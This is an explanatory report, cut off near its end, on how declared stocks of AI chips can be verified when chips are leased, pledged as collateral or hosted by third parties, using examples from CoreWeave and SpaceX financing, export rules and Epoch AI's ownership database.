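# Verifying declared stocks of AI chips when the hardware is leased, pledged or held by others

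## Who declares a stock of AI chips, and what exactly is declared?

AI chips are processors designed for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A declared stock is the number of AI chips, or the amount of computing power, that a company or government says it holds on a stated date. Companies declare stocks to export authorities, lenders and investors, and researchers have drafted treaties under which governments would declare theirs to one another. Verifying a declaration means checking whether it is true without relying on the word of the party that made it.

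A company that buys its chips outright, keeps them in its own building and uses them itself can declare its stock by counting them. But most of the companies that build the most advanced AI models do not own the chips on which they train and run them, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. A single chip may have an owner, a lender, a landlord and a tenant, each in a different country, and each would mean something different by "we have 10,000 chips".

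### Chips, racks and computing power

An invoice for "100 units" could mean 100 AI chips, 800 or 7,200, depending on whether a unit is a chip, a server or a rack. Data centers buy AI chips in assembled form. A server is a single computer, and an AI server usually contains several AI chips alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A standard server for Nvidia's H100 chip has eight. Servers are mounted in racks, which are cabinets with shared power and cooling. Some recent systems are sold as a whole rack that works as one machine, such as Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 chips.

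A new chip may do several times as much computation as an old one, so even an exact count of chips is a poor measure of what they can do. Regulators and researchers therefore often use a unit of computing power instead.

One such unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

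US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the H100 a TPP of 15,824. This is the chip's 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a figure that already includes the 2, multiplied by 16.

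Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with lower-precision numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP at both. Where the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains, and the calculation ignores any speed-up from sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. The same paper gives 4,800 as the TPP at which US controls apply to a chip whatever its size, and one H100 has more than three times that. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence when a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. TechCrunch put that at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

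Sources define the H100-equivalent differently. Epoch AI measures at 8 bits, while Scher and colleagues define the unit by the H100's 16-bit speed or its TPP. A chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at either bit length would count as one H100-equivalent under Scher and colleagues' definition but only about half of one under Epoch AI's, because an H100 runs roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Two honest declarations of the same hardware could differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

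### The parties around a chip

Take 10,000 AI chips in a data center in Malaysia. Five parties have something to do with them.

- A special-purpose company, which exists only to own these chips and borrow against them, has title: it is their legal owner.
- A bank lent the money to buy them. The special-purpose company pledged the chips in return, so the bank has a lien, a legal claim that allows it to take the chips if the borrower defaults.
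- A cloud company leases the chips and operates them. Its staff control the software and decide which customer's work runs on which machine.
- A data center host supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards. It has physical custody of hardware that belongs to someone else, which makes it a custodian.
- An AI developer in another country rents the computing power from the cloud company and sends its work over the internet. Its engineers may never see the chips.

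Export lawyers call the developer's position remote access. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting capacity. No hardware changes hands or crosses a border when the rental begins, so a customs record of the chips' shipment would not show the rental.

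Such arrangements rest on ordinary loan and lease contracts and are not suspicious in themselves, but they divide the information a checker needs among several parties. The host can count racks and read the electricity meter, but may have little idea whose work the machines are doing. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, made this point about Malaysian hosts in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), adding that most operators in the country have confidentiality agreements with their clients. The bank has the loan papers and whatever the borrower sends it. The developer knows how much computing power it pays for, but may not know which machines supply it.

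The government of the country where the chips are located may know less about them than any other party. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the US government for a list of the importers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use, but they will have to declare only the GPUs that are under US export controls. A full count of the AI chips in the country would need a broader requirement.

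US officials had dealt with this division of roles earlier. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule limiting the computing power that could go to many countries and offering approved data center companies a separate route. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that different parties may own the data center, guard it, own the computing hardware, handle its cybersecurity and have access to its computing power. BIS decided that the hardware owner should apply for approval. An owner that could not vouch for everything on the form had to name the other parties, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the problem of whom to ask remains.

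### Who declares to whom

Export authorities want to know which chips are going where and for whom. Exporters and buyers provide this information in licence applications and in reports after shipment. US rules, for instance, currently require monthly reports on some shipments to American-owned sites abroad.

Lenders ask borrowers to declare the hardware that secures a loan. The lender cares whether the chips exist, whether the borrower owns them and whether another lender has a better claim to them.

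A company's published accounts usually contain no chip count. They give a money value for equipment, which may cover buildings, cables and generators as well as AI chips. But by presenting the accounts as fair, management makes claims about the assets behind that value. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, lists these claims in its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*. Two of them are that the assets exist at the given date and that the company holds or controls rights to them.

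No treaty yet has states declare their chip stocks to each other, but detailed proposals exist. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have each state file a register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, so three eight-chip H100 servers in a building would have to be declared, but two would not. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, so a state could not shrink its declared stock by reporting breakdowns.

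The incentive to misreport a stock depends on which of these audiences receives the declaration. A borrower gains by overstating, since more chips support a bigger loan, and a company courting investors has a similar temptation. Parties under a limit, such as a state whose treaty caps its unmonitored chips or a data center close to the 12 million TPP line, gain by understating. Scher and colleagues clearly expect understatement, since their draft forbids states to conceal chips or to split up large groups to stay under the threshold.

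Diversion means moving hardware to a place or user that the rules or the sale contract forbid. Someone who ships chips from an approved data center to a forbidden buyer needs the authorities to believe the chips are still there, so they hide the diversion by overstating the stock at the approved site. A company can also have reason to overstate and understate its stock at the same time, giving its bank a high number and an export authority a low one. Anyone who can see both declarations could compare them as a simple first test.

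### Existence and completeness

Auditors check a declaration for existence, meaning that everything declared is real, and for completeness, meaning that everything the declaration should cover is declared. A borrower that lists chips it never bought fails on existence, and a state that leaves a data center off its register fails on completeness. When someone moves chips from a declared site to a secret one, the declaration fails on existence at the first site and on completeness at the second.

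The PCAOB's standard also treats rights separately. The cloud company in Malaysia could show an auditor 10,000 real, running chips and still be wrong to say it owns them.

A test that can detect overstatement in a declaration may be useless for detecting understatement, and vice versa. The PCAOB tells auditors that the relevance of evidence depends partly on which of the two they designed the procedure to find. To check that declared chips exist, an inspector starts from the list and looks for the chips on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this for states: governments report their data centers and the chips inside, keep a registry up to date, and admit inspectors who look for a random sample of the registered chips. If the sample is large enough and the inspectors choose it themselves, a government that declares a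 large number of nonexistent chips risks being caught.

Checking a sample of the declared chips cannot reveal a chip that was left off the declaration. To test whether the declaration is complete, the checker needs evidence from outside it, such as factory output, sales records, electricity use or insiders' accounts. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced chips. They concede a weakness of this approach: millions of AI chips are already in circulation and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally.

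The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the same gap for decades, because checking the nuclear material a state declares doesn't show that the state has declared everything. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 other states that had accepted the same extra access for inspectors, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction about how AI chips are used. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses follow the rules, and separately that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centers or hidden ones.

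### Whose chips are they? Epoch AI's convention

A declaration can't be judged complete until someone has decided which chips belong in it. Epoch AI had to decide this for a public database of who owns the world's AI chips, and it published its reasoning. Epoch estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

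Epoch AI's database assigns rented computing power to the cloud company, not the customer. It applies no strict legal or financial test of ownership, so some of the chips it lists under a technology company may partly belong to a data center developer or outside investors, often through a special-purpose company, as with some of xAI's data centers. Other chips belong wholly to the technology company but serve as collateral for its debts, and the database makes no deduction for that. Epoch AI advises readers not to use the figures to judge a company's assets. As of early 2026, the database did not track which country the chips were in.

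Whoever counts the chips must also choose when to start counting each one. Most of the figures are based on the revenue that chip vendors report, and vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The count can therefore include a chip weeks or months before anyone uses it, but it excludes unsold chips in the vendor's inventory.

These conventions strongly affect the results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and five large American companies together with over 70%. Google's figure includes what it rents out to others. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the heaviest users of AI chips but own very few of the chips they use, so a ranking by ownership nearly leaves them out. Chinese companies' share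 is put at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but this excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, so it does not measure how much of the world's AI computing power Chinese companies can use.

The convention suits Epoch AI's purpose of describing who controls computing power, because it assigns each chip to one party. But Scher and Thiergart want chips in fewer places so that inspectors have fewer sites to watch, and they argue that the location of the chips matters more for this than who owns or uses them. The November 2026 US rule instead depends on the customer, including customers that train or supply models on behalf of someone else, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026).

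Epoch AI would most likely list the 10,000 chips in Malaysia under the cloud company and not mention the bank or the host. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would require Malaysia to put the chips on its register. A US export official applying the November rule would ask where the AI developer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered.

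## How are AI chips leased and used as collateral?

AI chips cost so much that many companies borrow to buy them or lease them instead. Either way, several parties have rights in the same chip, as in the Malaysian example. This is normal and lawful. A borrower commits fraud when it promises the same right twice, for example by telling two banks that each has the first claim on a server.

### A loan repaid from a customer's payments

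In August 2023 CoreWeave (2023), an American company that rents out AI computing power, announced a $2.3 billion loan led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. Hu, in *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips*, reported that the collateral was Nvidia hardware, which the lenders could seize if the borrower failed to repay. The borrower was a special-purpose company, which CoreWeave later identified in a filing as CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. II. Lenders had made smaller loans against computing hardware before. According to Data Gravity's essay for investors, *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), this loan was new in its size and in placing both the chips and the customers' contracts in one special-purpose company.

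CoreWeave used the same basic structure in March 2026 for a loan of up to $8.5 billion. The steps below come from press reports and CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), its notice to the US securities regulator.

1. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, to own the hardware and owe the debt.
2. The subsidiary's assets include a contract with a customer that will use the chips. The customer is Meta, the owner of Facebook, and its contracts are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).
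3. The subsidiary borrows in stages until June 2027 and buys servers and related equipment with the money. Converge Digest put the amount available at first at about $7.5 billion, with the rest to follow as the equipment comes into steady operation.
4. Meta pays for computing power, and the subsidiary uses the payments to repay the lenders by the end of March 2032.
5. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can claim nearly everything it owns. They can also take over the subsidiary itself, because its immediate parent has pledged all the shares to them.

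Keeping the chips in a separate company protects the lenders if CoreWeave goes bankrupt, since CoreWeave's other creditors have no direct claim on the subsidiary's property. CoreWeave also gets some protection because it guarantees the debt only if specified "bad acts" occur. The lenders could not normally make it pay just because Meta had stopped paying. From mid-2027 at the latest, the subsidiary must keep its income at 1.15 times its debt payments.

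Lenders look at the customer at least as closely as at the chips, and they plan to be repaid before any used chips have to be sold. The March loan costs 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Another CoreWeave loan, signed in May 2026, costs 4.5 points above it, and in August CoreWeave agreed to pay 5.5 points above it on another. Data Gravity attributes the gap to differences in the customers' credit and the length of their contracts, saying the hardware is much the same. It also searched the August loan agreement for terms such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "loan-to-value" and found none of them.

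A large chip-backed loan is weaker evidence of a declared stock than it might seem, because lenders who are paid on time have little reason to count the chips. The customer's payments suggest that working machines exist somewhere, but they don't identify the machines.

### What the lender may inspect

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the May loan of up to $3.1 billion is public. It requires a search for existing liens on the borrower and its parent before the lenders make the first payment. For later payments, the borrower must supply purchase orders for the new equipment. CoreWeave may also buy servers itself and then sell them to the borrowing subsidiary, so a server's owner can change without the server being moved. The lenders' representative receives the invoices for these sales.

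In some cases the borrower must also get the customer to confirm in writing (an email is enough) that it has accepted the machines. The confirmation is useful evidence because it comes from someone other than the borrower.

After each payment the borrower has to send the lenders information about the hardware:

- Within 60 days of borrowing, it sends the serial numbers of the server racks it bought with the money.
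- Within 15 business days of the end of each month, it reports on construction and installation.
- Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, it reports on operations.
- It promptly reports any damage or loss, including theft, that costs more than $80 million.

The serial numbers identify racks, and a single rack may contain 72 chips. The borrower must make commercially reasonable efforts to pass on any document it receives that lists the individual GPUs, but it has no duty to draw up such a list. Someone could remove chips from a rack and the lender's list of racks would still be correct.

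The threshold for reporting losses is also high. If a chip and its share of the server are worth $50,000, 1,500 chips could disappear without reaching the $80 million threshold. Another clause requires notice if a "material portion" of the collateral is damaged or destroyed, but does not mention theft. The customer would probably be the first to notice missing chips, since it would be paying for machines that no longer responded.

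The administrative agent, a bank that deals with the borrower on behalf of all the lenders, can send people to inspect the borrower's property at reasonable times after giving notice. The borrower pays for one visit a year. An individual lender can send its own people only during a default. The agreement expressly says that the agent has no obligation to the lenders to inspect anything, so years could pass without a visit and without anyone breaching the contract.

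Entering the building may require the data center host's consent. Under the agreement, the borrower must seek a collateral access agreement from each host. Such an agreement typically lets the lender enter and remove its collateral. The borrower only has to use "best efforts" to get one for its existing sites and "commercially reasonable efforts" for new ones, so a host could refuse without putting the borrower in breach.

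The borrower also promises not to sell its GPU servers or, with listed exceptions, give anyone else a lien on them. If it breaks these promises, the lenders may eventually be able to demand their money back, but they first have to discover the breach.

CoreWeave has taken out several such loans through different subsidiaries and may soon take out another. UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026), summarising a CNBC report, describes a planned $4.3 billion CoreWeave loan that also depends on a Meta contract. Identical servers working for the same customer could then belong to two subsidiaries and secure debts owed to two groups of lenders. Counting the servers in the building would not show which subsidiary owned each one.

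### A lease from an outside owner

CoreWeave owns its pledged chips through subsidiaries, while SpaceX, the rocket company that now also runs Elon Musk's AI business, chose to lease. In November 2026, investors agreed to provide about $43 billion or $44 billion (reports differ) for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), an article on a German investment site, put the cost of the chips at about $47.3 billion.

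A special-purpose entity called Saturn Funding Trust sells notes, which are tradable debts, to investors. CNBC reports that the trust passes the money to another company, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX. Reuters also identified a separate buyer, an affiliate of Apollo, the investment firm that led the deal alongside Goldman Sachs (carried by CNA as *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*). But according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, the trust buys the chips itself. SpaceX does not get title to the chips in either version, but the reports disagree about who does.

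SpaceX pays rent for about five years. The rent is 5% of the financed cost plus interest on the unpaid balance, according to *SpaceX Anleihe*, and Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX pays quarterly. Twenty quarterly payments of 5% would cover the whole financed cost in five years.

The contract puts almost all the risk of loss on SpaceX. It is a "triple-net" lease, so the tenant pays the running costs, and a "hell-or-high-water" lease, so the rent is due whatever happens. According to World Journal's *SpaceX發債320億美元買Nvidia晶片 銀行先設防*, SpaceX must pay even if the equipment fails or a natural disaster strikes. A lease payment therefore doesn't prove that the leased chip still exists.

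If SpaceX itself stops paying, the investors would depend on recovering and selling the chips, so they care where the chips are. SpaceX plans to put data centers in orbit, and some lenders wanted a guarantee that their collateral would stay on Earth, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Mint's *Why are SpaceX lenders worried*. SpaceX says these chips are for use on Earth, but it is not publicly known whether the final contract requires this.

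Even on Earth, the chips' owner will depend on the lessee, SpaceX, for information about them. The rating agency Moody's expects the chips to go to American data centers that SpaceX mostly owns, controls and operates, according to UA.News' *SpaceX creditors sought ban on launching pledged chips into space*. SpaceX will therefore usually be lessee, operator and custodian at once, with no separate host to confirm or contradict its count.

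The investors have also committed their money before any chips have arrived to be counted. The leases begin when the equipment is delivered, in the first half of 2027. Until then, a declaration could accurately describe the chips as financed or ordered, but not as held.

### Sale and leaseback

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment it owns and immediately rents it from the buyer. The company gets cash and keeps using the equipment.

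In the SpaceX deal, by contrast, SpaceX never owns the chips. The same is true of an October 2025 arrangement for xAI, Musk's AI company, which was then separate from SpaceX. TechRepublic's *Musk's xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025) describes the chips as leased "back" to xAI, but the special-purpose company was to buy them directly from Nvidia.

Suppose a cloud company bought 1,000 servers last year and now sells them to an investment fund, which leases them back to it for four years. The servers don't move and the same staff run them. The company still has the original invoices in its name, and an inspector who matched those invoices to the servers would find all 1,000. But the invoices would prove only that the company had bought the servers, which the fund now owns.

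CoreWeave's May loan agreement forbids the borrower from making such sales. Without that rule, another party could claim title to the hardware that serves as the lenders' collateral.

### Renting the capacity to someone else

A company that leases chips may in turn rent out their computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that SpaceX agreed in 2026 to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in its Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX made a similar deal with Google for about 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month.

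SpaceX does not own all the hardware it uses. Fortune (2026) found in SpaceX's stock-market filing that an xAI subsidiary had leased GPUs from Valor, an investment firm, as part of three leases worth $20 billion. If Anthropic uses any of those GPUs, several parties are connected to the same chip: a Valor company owns it, that company's lenders have a lien on it, SpaceX rents and operates it, and Anthropic is the customer.

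The parties in the chain can also change while the chip stays where it is. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan lets the company rent the capacity to other customers, on certain conditions, when the first contracts end, while the lenders keep their lien.

### Guarantors and the chips' resale value

Chip-backed finance may soon involve more parties. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan for investment firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and KKR, to arrange $500 billion of financing for AI developers, with Nvidia's chips as collateral. Data Gravity reports that Nvidia kept an option to support $125 billion of the financing.

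Lenders doubt that the chips will hold their value long enough. Nvidia argues that its most advanced GPUs can earn money for up to ten years, but some banks and credit investors count on only three or four, according to Mint, citing Reuters. There is little history of used-chip prices against which to check these estimates.

One remedy is a residual-value guarantee, in which a guarantor promises to make up the difference if the chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Nvidia at first offered to cover no more than 25%, but bankers now expect some deals to need stronger guarantees or customer contracts as well. Broadcom, another chip company, has already guaranteed more than 80% of a $35 billion financing linked to computing power for Anthropic. Depending on the contract, a guarantor that has to pay may take over some of the lender's rights, so a chipmaker could end up with a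 claim on a chip years after selling it.

Cautious lenders also want to be repaid sooner. If an owner repays a loan after four years and the chips still work, it can lawfully pledge them to a new lender once the first has released its lien. An inspector therefore may not be able to rely on a lender's list of collateral from 2027, even an accurate one, to establish who has a claim in 2032.

### How one server appears on two balance sheets

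Companies in the United States account for leases under a standard called ASC 842, and those in many other countries use IFRS 16. Both require a company that leases equipment from another to record most leases of more than a year on its balance sheet, which lists its assets and debts on a given date. The right to use the equipment is recorded as an asset. The remaining rent is recorded as a debt, at a reduced value because money due later is worth less than money now.

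Take a server that costs $300,000 and should last six years. Its owner leases it out for $75,000 a year, payable at the end of each year. With an interest rate of 8%, three years of rent are worth:

$75,000/1.08 + $75,000/1.08² + $75,000/1.08³ ≈ $193,000

Five years of the same rent are worth about $299,000, almost the full price of the server. The two leases produce different accounts on the first day:

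| | Owner's asset | Tenant's asset | Tenant's debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year lease | Server: $300,000 | Right to use it: $193,000 | $193,000 |
| Five-year lease | Money due under the lease, plus any value left at the end: $300,000 | Right to use it: $299,000 | $299,000 |

The three-year lease is an operating lease for the owner. The owner will get back a server with half its life left, so it keeps the server on its books and gradually writes down its value. The tenant also records its right to use the server, so both balance sheets correctly show an asset for the same server.

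Under the five-year lease, the tenant uses up most of the server's life and pays for nearly all its value, so accounting standards treat the owner much like a lender. The owner keeps legal title but replaces the server on its balance sheet with the money it is owed. Anyone who searched the owner's accounts for computer hardware would therefore miss the server.

Tom's Hardware calls the SpaceX arrangement a finance lease, the usual name for this second kind of lease. It also says the deal keeps the risks off SpaceX's books, which is misleading. According to UA.News' summary of the CNBC report, a representative of the rating agency KBRA expected the notes to stay off SpaceX's balance sheet but said SpaceX would have to recognise related liabilities once the leases began. Investors who looked only for the notes would miss a large obligation.

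In a sale and leaseback, a company sells a server and leases it back from the buyer. If the lease has terms like those of the five-year lease, US accounting rules do not treat the transaction as a sale. The seller keeps the server on its balance sheet and records the cash it received as a loan, even though the contract has transferred legal title to the buyer.

Many cloud customers record no asset for the chips they use. A contract counts as a lease only if it gives the customer control over particular equipment. If the cloud company can freely move the customer's work from one server to another, and gains by doing so, the customer is buying a service, and the chips don't appear on its balance sheet even if it uses thousands of them every day.

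Lenders and borrowers can also agree on their own accounting rules. CoreWeave's May loan agreement uses the lease rules in force at the end of 2018, before ASC 842 took effect for most listed companies, to test whether the borrower has kept its financial promises. Under those rules, lessees left operating leases off their balance sheets. A lease may therefore appear as an asset and a debt in the published accounts but be missing from the figures that the lenders use.

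## How can one chip be counted several times, or not at all?

Five parties have an interest in the 10,000 chips in Malaysia: the special-purpose company, the bank, the cloud company, the host and the AI developer. If each party reports every chip in which it has an interest, each truthfully reports 10,000, and the five reports add up to 50,000.

The same chips can go uncounted if the question is worded differently. Suppose a government asks companies how many chips they "own and operate". All five parties can truthfully answer zero, because the special-purpose company only owns the chips, the cloud company only operates them, and the other three do neither.

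### Title, location and use

A counting rule has to assign each chip to exactly one party or country so that no chip is counted more than once or left out. The rule could go by who has title to the chip, where the chip is, or who controls its use.

Say the special-purpose company is registered in Ireland and the AI developer is German. The developer also owns another 4,000 chips, which it uses itself but keeps in a data center in Ireland. Between them, the three countries have some connection to 14,000 chips:

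| | By title | By location | By control of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Germany | 4,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Total | 14,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

Any of the three rules gives the right total if every country follows it. But if each country picked the rule that gave it the most chips, Ireland would declare 10,000, Malaysia 10,000 and Germany 14,000, making 34,000 in all. If each picked the rule that gave it the fewest, all three would declare zero.

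Control of use is the hardest of these to define. The developer decides what the Malaysian chips compute, but the cloud company decides which machines do the work and can cut the developer off. The table lists the developer as having control, though the cloud company could reasonably claim it too. Chips can also be counted twice when customers share them. If one developer rents 10,000 chips by day and another rents them by night, each can say it uses 10,000. Counting chip-hours would avoid this, since each developer uses 120,000 a day out of the 240,000 available.

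A plan reported in March 2026 shows how much a count can depend on the counting rule. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips would go to Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. A Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, would own and operate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The chips would count as Aolani's by title, Malaysia's by location and a Chinese company's by use. Title may be the least informative of the three here, since the hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, Aolani had about $100 million worth at the time, and it was unclear who would pay for the rest.

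*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much computing power could be attributed to a different country if it were counted by the operator's nationality instead of by location. The paper covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. US companies ran 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the money invested. Chinese companies ran 8% of the projects, which accounted for 5% of the money.

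Those are shares of money, which Richardson and colleagues use as a stand-in for computing power because few projects disclose their chips. The figures also include planned sites. Richardson and colleagues could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the money, so the true American and Chinese shares could both be higher.

### The overlap between two declarations

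Suppose company A declares 60,000 chips and company B declares 50,000. If both declarations are accurate, the number of chips they cover together is:

true stock = A + B − overlap

The overlap is the number of chips that appear in both declarations. The true stock is 110,000 if there is no overlap and 60,000 if every chip that B declares is also on A's list. The declared totals are consistent with any number in between, so the uncertainty is as large as the smaller declaration.

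Other evidence can narrow the range. If both companies keep all their chips on one campus with enough power for only 80,000, at least 30,000 chips must be in both declarations. If a contract shows that B rents 20,000 chips from A, and both companies declare them, the true stock can't exceed 90,000.

With more than two declarations, knowing how many chips each pair has in common may not be enough to work out the total. For example, three companies might each declare 10,000 chips, with every pair of companies having 5,000 in common. The total is 20,000 if all three share the same 5,000 chips, but 15,000 if no chip is on all three lists.

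Breaking the totals down by model or purchase date helps only a little, because the totals still don't show whether two declarations include the same H100. A checker who has an identifier for every chip can merge the lists from any number of declarations, delete the repeats and count the rest. But the lists must identify the same kind of object. A lender's list of rack serial numbers won't match a host's list of chip serial numbers unless someone has recorded which chips are in which rack.

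A strict counting rule could in theory eliminate the overlap, for example by having every country declare only the chips within its borders. But the totals alone would not show whether countries had followed the rule.

### Where double counting and gaps come from

Most of the common causes of double counting can also leave a chip out, depending on which party uses which definition or date.

| Cause | How two parties count the chip | How neither counts it |
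|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | The owner counts by title and the tenant by use | The owner leaves out chips it has leased to others, and the tenant leaves out chips it doesn't own |
| Subletting | Every company in the chain reports the chips it rents out | Each company expects another to report them |
| Parent and special-purpose company | Both report the special-purpose company's chips | The parent reports only what it owns directly, and the special-purpose company files no report |
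| Chips in transit | The seller counts them until delivery and the buyer from dispatch | The seller stops at dispatch and the buyer starts on arrival |
| Different reporting dates | The seller reports on 31 December, sells the chips in mid-January, and the buyer reports on 31 January | The buyer reports on 31 December and the seller on 31 January |
| Announced and installed capacity | The buyer reports chips on order that are still in the supplier's stock | The buyer reports only running chips, and these are waiting for electricity |

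"GPU" can mean a chip package or one of the pieces of silicon, called dies, inside it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation. Epoch AI treats these as 3 million, because each Blackwell package contains two dies and Huang was counting dies. Huang put shipments of the previous generation, Hopper, at 4 million. Adding his two figures gives 10 million, but the total is 7 million if each package counts as one chip.

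Categories of owner can overlap too. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that foreign governments support, and these projects supplied about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Private companies own most of them, according to Epoch AI, and many of the owners are probably "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Adding the chips in sovereign AI projects to those owned by neoclouds would therefore count many chips twice.

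Chains of subletting are common even among the largest companies. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it to its customers. Nvidia's own cloud business mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back. If Nvidia declared the chips behind its cloud service and the buyers declared the chips they had bought, the same chips would appear in both declarations.

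Joint ownership causes a similar problem. According to Epoch AI, xAI and outside investors jointly own Colossus 2, a data center near Memphis. Its chips would be counted twice if both sides reported the whole site, and not at all if each side reported only what it owned outright. Each could report a percentage share instead, but inspectors can't physically check a percentage share, so one party would still need to answer for the whole site during an inspection.

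A census that asked only chipmakers and cloud companies would miss the chips held by companies that assemble servers. The chipmakers have already booked these chips as sold, and the cloud companies that ordered the servers may not have received them yet. A census that left out the chipmakers would miss their unsold stock, which can be large. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

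An official figure may lack a clear date or definition. On 5 February 2026 Amazon said that more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". "Landed" could mean that the chips had reached Amazon or that they were running, and the figure could be for the end of December or the day of the announcement. Epoch AI used 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggested that these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%.

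The gap between plans and installed chips can be much larger. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would buy 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for Stargate Abilene, a data center campus in Texas. Epoch AI estimated that about 100,000 were installed by September 2025, and not all 400,000 were in place in April 2026. Several companies could describe the site as theirs, because Oracle reportedly buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the campus, and OpenAI uses the computing power.

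### Oracle's chips and the "Other" category

Epoch AI counted some chips twice in its database of chip owners. Nvidia chips that it does not credit to a named company go under "Other". Suppose there are 100 chips and the named companies have 75, which leaves 25 for "Other". If someone forgets to subtract one named company's 5 chips, "Other" becomes 30 and the database adds up to 105.

On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had corrected a double-counting error. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so it counted some chips under both headings. The error had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%.

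After the correction, the ownership figures again agreed with Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip sales. Comparing the owners' total with sales is a good way to find this kind of mistake, because owners can't have more chips than manufacturers have sold. But the comparison can't detect a chip listed under the wrong owner, because that doesn't change the total. For example, Epoch AI mostly counts xAI's chips once they are running, but counts most other companies' chips on delivery. Chips that xAI has received but not switched on may therefore be counted under "Other".

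### How central banks count gold they have lent

Central banks have had a similar problem with gold. A country's official reserves are the gold and foreign assets that its central bank can draw on in a crisis, for example to pay for imports or support the currency. Countries report these reserves under International Monetary Fund (IMF) standards.

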